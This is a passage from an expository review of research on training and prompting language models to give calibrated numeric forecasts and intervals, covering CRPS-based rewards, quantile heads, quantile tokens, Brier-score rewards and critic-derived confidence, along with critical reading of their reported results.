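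Averaging quantiles is easier than averaging probabilities if the models state the same levels, because averaging probabilities requires a CDF for each answer. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* describes how researchers built CDFs from 23 quantiles by drawing straight lines between them and assuming no probability beyond the 1st and 99th percentiles. If a language model gave five quantiles, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, the same assumption would give no probability to values outside that range. The researchers also tried a trimmed average of the probabilities, which drops the highest and lowest ones at each value and so gives narrower intervals.

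Pooling the distributions from repeated calls to one model may help little. In the earlier airport example, pooling raised the standard deviation only from 7.5 to 7.7 million, and neither kind of average removes mistakes that all the calls share.

### Rewarding a set of samples

Training can change the distributions themselves. In reinforcement learning, a model generates several answers to a question, each answer gets a reward, and the model becomes more likely to produce the answers with higher rewards. If the reward is the negative squared error of each answer, the model does best by giving the mean every time, so training removes the spread in its answers even when the outcome is uncertain.

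Park and colleagues designed their Distribution-Aware Reward to avoid this. The model gives 12 answers to each question, and CRPS scores them as a set. Each answer's reward is its leave-one-out contribution, meaning how much worse the set's score would be without it.

In their example, the truth is 5 and the model has answered 3, 4 and 8. The average distance to the truth is 2, and half the average distance between answers is 1.11, so the CRPS of the set is 0.89. Removing each answer in turn gives:

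| Answer | CRPS without it | Its contribution | Its squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 0.36 | 9 |

The answer 8 is the furthest from the truth but gets as much reward as 4, because it is the only answer above the truth. The 3 adds little beyond what the 4 provides. Training compares the rewards within each set, so it makes 4 and 8 more likely and 3 less likely. Training on squared error would have made 8 less likely.

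The reward uses the uncorrected CRPS formula, so it slightly favours distributions that are too narrow, as Park and colleagues acknowledge.

They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on five datasets covering the running time and memory use of code and three properties of molecules. They compared their reward with a squared-error reward and with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the correct number token by token. On average across the datasets, the actual coverage of the 90% intervals differed from 90% by 3 percentage points with their reward, 15 with fine-tuning and 42 with the squared-error reward.

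However, those figures come from after a further step that rescaled the spread of every method's samples. The raw samples were much too narrow. A calibrated ensemble's standard deviation should be about as large as its typical error, but for the molecules the errors were several times larger than the spread:

| Property | Fine-tuning | Squared-error reward | Distribution-Aware Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
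| Solubility in water | 5.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Hydration energy | 8.7 | 14.3 | 7.6 |
| Affinity for fat | 3.7 | 14.7 | 6.1 |

The values are the root-mean-square error of the averaged prediction divided by the standard deviation of the samples. The new reward clearly limits the damage that a squared-error reward does, but fine-tuning gave a more suitable spread for one of the three properties. Most of the good coverage probably came from the rescaling. The training seems to have made the spread better reflect which predictions are likely to be wrong, since it gave the closest match between spread and error across individual examples.

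The results on code running time also suggest that the samples remained too narrow. The model's answers fell on both sides of the truth in 53.6% of cases, up from 37.7%, but twelve independent draws from the right distribution would do so about 85% of the time.

The new reward had the best raw CRPS on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, running time, fine-tuning did better, with 0.307 against 0.339. Park and colleagues attribute this result to a few very difficult examples and report that the order reverses when they exclude the worst 2%. But overprecision does the most harm in those cases, so excluding them removes much of what the score should measure.

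### Predicting the quantiles directly

A model can output quantiles directly instead of writing them as text. In *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction*, Vedula, Dhyani and colleagues (2025) replaced the part of the model that chooses the next token with a "quantile head" that outputs 200 quantiles at once. They trained the model and the head together on real prices, using a smoothed pinball loss.

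The data were listings for Amazon products, used cars and boats. One of the comparison methods took the prices of similar listings as the distribution:

| Listings | Method | Calibration error | CRPS skill | Width of 95% interval, relative to price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon products | Mistral-7B with quantile head | 0.042 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| | Similar listings | 0.01 | 0.42 | 6.12 |
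| Used cars | Mistral-7B with quantile head | 0.054 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| | Similar listings | 0.022 | 0.62 | 2.64 |
| Boats | Mistral-7B with quantile head | 0.076 | 0.73 | 1.28 |
| | Similar listings | 0.025 | 0.39 | 7.87 |

Calibration error is the average gap between a quantile's level and the share of true prices below it, so an error of 0.042 means about 4 percentage points. CRPS skill is 0 for a forecaster who always gives the overall distribution of prices and 1 for a perfect one. The similar listings are better calibrated than the trained model, but their intervals are 6 to 13 times as wide and their CRPS is much worse.

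Training on the whole distribution also improved the central estimate. The median's average error was 16.9% for Amazon products, compared with 20.8% for a version trained to give a single price. For used cars it was 6.3%, compared with 9.8%.

These results come from cleaned data. Vedula and colleagues used a language model to find listings whose prices looked wrong and removed them from both the training and test sets. This removed about a sixth of the products in the Amazon data. The prices may really have been wrong, since people agreed with more than 94% of the language model's judgments. But a deployed pricing model would still encounter such listings, and its intervals would miss their prices more often.

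In *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context*, Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) added 99 special tokens to the end of the input, one for each percentile, so that the model could use different parts of the text for different quantiles. They also gave the model eight similar items, each with nine quantiles of its outcomes.

They tested the method on Airbnb prices and on how long Stack Overflow questions wait for an answer. For the waiting times, the average error of Qwen3-4B's quantiles was 267% with an ordinary quantile head, 99% after adding the similar items and 84% after adding the special tokens too. Airbnb had over ten times as much training data, and the error there fell much less, from 30.3% to 27.8% and then to 26.9%.

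The new method's intervals were also far narrower, often less than half as wide as those of a quantile head given the same similar items. But Zhu and colleagues don't report coverage, so it isn't clear whether narrower was better. The training targets give some reason to doubt it, because each item needed only four observed outcomes, from which they interpolated all 99 percentiles. The extreme percentiles of four observations are close to their minimum and maximum, and that range would contain a fifth independent observation only 60% of the time, as in the naive sampling account of people's intervals.

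Zhu and colleagues also compared training losses. Pinball loss produced intervals more than 40 times as wide as those from their preferred loss, yet its CRPS skill was better (0.53 against 0.47). They call the wide intervals impractical, which seems right, but coverage figures would show whether the narrow ones were too narrow.

A newer approach keeps the ordinary digit tokens. In the earlier two-digit example, the chance of 41 million or fewer is the chance that the first digit is "3", plus the chance of a "4" followed by "0" or "1", which is 0.3 + 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.78. The calculation needs only the probabilities along the digits of 41, not the probability of every smaller number. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels*, use this shortcut to train a model on CRPS without drawing samples. The shortcut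 also allows training on incomplete facts, such as "more than 45 million". They report more accurate distributions of code running times with two models.

### Rewarding stated probabilities

Quantile heads and sampled ensembles don't teach a model to state its uncertainty in words. Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closer in *GPU Forecasters*, where they trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, to predict how much faster one GPU program would run than another. The model reasons briefly and then gives a probability for each of eight ranges of speedup, much as people do in the SPIES method.

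The reward was 1 point for naming the correct range, plus up to 1 point for the quality of the probabilities. One version measured quality with CRPS and another with the Brier score, which adds up squared errors over the ranges and ignores how far apart the ranges are. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proves that, for single answers, adding a Brier score to a reward for correctness favours models that are both accurate and calibrated.

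| Reward | Change in calibration error (from 0.441) | Change in speedup recovered (from 82.9%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct range only | −0.031 | −1.3 points |
| Correct range and CRPS | −0.025 | −1.1 points |
| Correct range and Brier score | −0.106 | +2.1 points |

The last column measures how useful the forecasts were for finding the fastest programs. Its changes are smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the untrained model. The Brier score's effect on calibration is clearer, but a gap of about 34 percentage points remained between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

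Surprisingly, CRPS did no better than rewarding correctness alone, perhaps because the CRPS reward is small. If the model puts all its probability on the range next to the correct one, moving half of it to the correct range gains 0.75 points under the Brier score but only 0.11 under CRPS, far less than the one point awarded for the correct range. The calibration measure also favours the Brier score, because it considers only the model's confidence in its top choice. Khan and colleagues don't report whether CRPS training improved the CRPS of the forecasts, which would be the fairer test.

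### Reading confidence from the critic

Some reinforcement learning methods train a second network, called a critic, to predict the model's reward. If the reward is the negative absolute error, the critic learns to predict the size of the model's error. Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues (2026), in *From Critic to Confidence*, keep the critic after training and use its prediction as a measure of confidence.

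A predicted error could provide the spread for an interval. If errors follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation is about 1.25 times the average absolute error, so a predicted error of 6 million passengers implies a standard deviation of 7.5 million. Dhaliwal and colleagues test only whether the critic ranks predictions correctly from most to least reliable. On estimates of carbohydrates in meals and prices of appliances, the critic ranked them better than token probabilities or the confidence the models stated in words.

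The critic-based method also improved the central estimates, though not as much as supervised fine-tuning did. For the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, the average error for carbohydrates fell from 18.1 grams to 11.1 with the critic-based method and to 10.2 with fine-tuning.

### Do the gains carry over to other questions?

Most of these studies tested a model on the kind of question it had trained on. Vedula and colleagues used only prices, and Khan and colleagues trained and tested on the same six programming tasks. Zhu and colleagues held out Los Angeles from the Airbnb data, and the errors there were lower than on the main test. They acknowledge that this was a mild change, because the training data contained many other American listings. The model could also look up similar Los Angeles listings and their prices.

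Dhaliwal and colleagues ran the hardest test, applying the carbohydrate model to meals described in languages such as Tagalog and Amharic, and the appliance model to electronics. The critic still ranked predictions better than the other confidence measures did. But the 4-billion-parameter model's average carbohydrate error was 23.5 grams, about twice its error on the original test. A critic that kept predicting errors averaging around 11 grams could rank the meals perfectly and still imply intervals half as wide as they should be. The critic may therefore rank well in a new domain without being calibrated there, and an analyst would need some questions with known answers from that domain to rescale the intervals.

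Training on a narrow task can also make a model worse at other tasks. After supervised fine-tuning, the smaller model responded to 73% of 500 unrelated requests with a carbohydrate estimate, up from 33% before training. After training with the critic-based method, it did so for 8% or 29% of them, depending on the reward.

Open-ended forecasting is even further from these tasks. Park and colleagues exclude quantities that involve forecasting over time, and the other studies predict prices, waiting times, running times or nutrients from a description. Each of those tasks has one unit and thousands of similar examples, whereas open-ended forecasting questions may ask for next year's airport traffic, a silver deficit or a count of measles cases, which have little in common.

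Too little data could also be an obstacle. A model with a quantile head had an average error of 39.8% on Amazon prices after 1,000 training examples and 24.3% after 100,000. QuantSightBench has 1,000 questions, and many of their outcomes depend on the same few months of events, so they provide less information than 1,000 unrelated prices.

Forecasting may also depend more on reasoning, which Park and colleagues turned off for their main results. When they turned it on for the solubility task, the trained model's error rose from 0.73 to 1.01 and its answers varied less. But the model was small and reasoning may help little with that task, so a stronger model could well benefit from reasoning about airport traffic. Khan and colleagues trained a model that reasons before it states probabilities, and its calibration improved only modestly.
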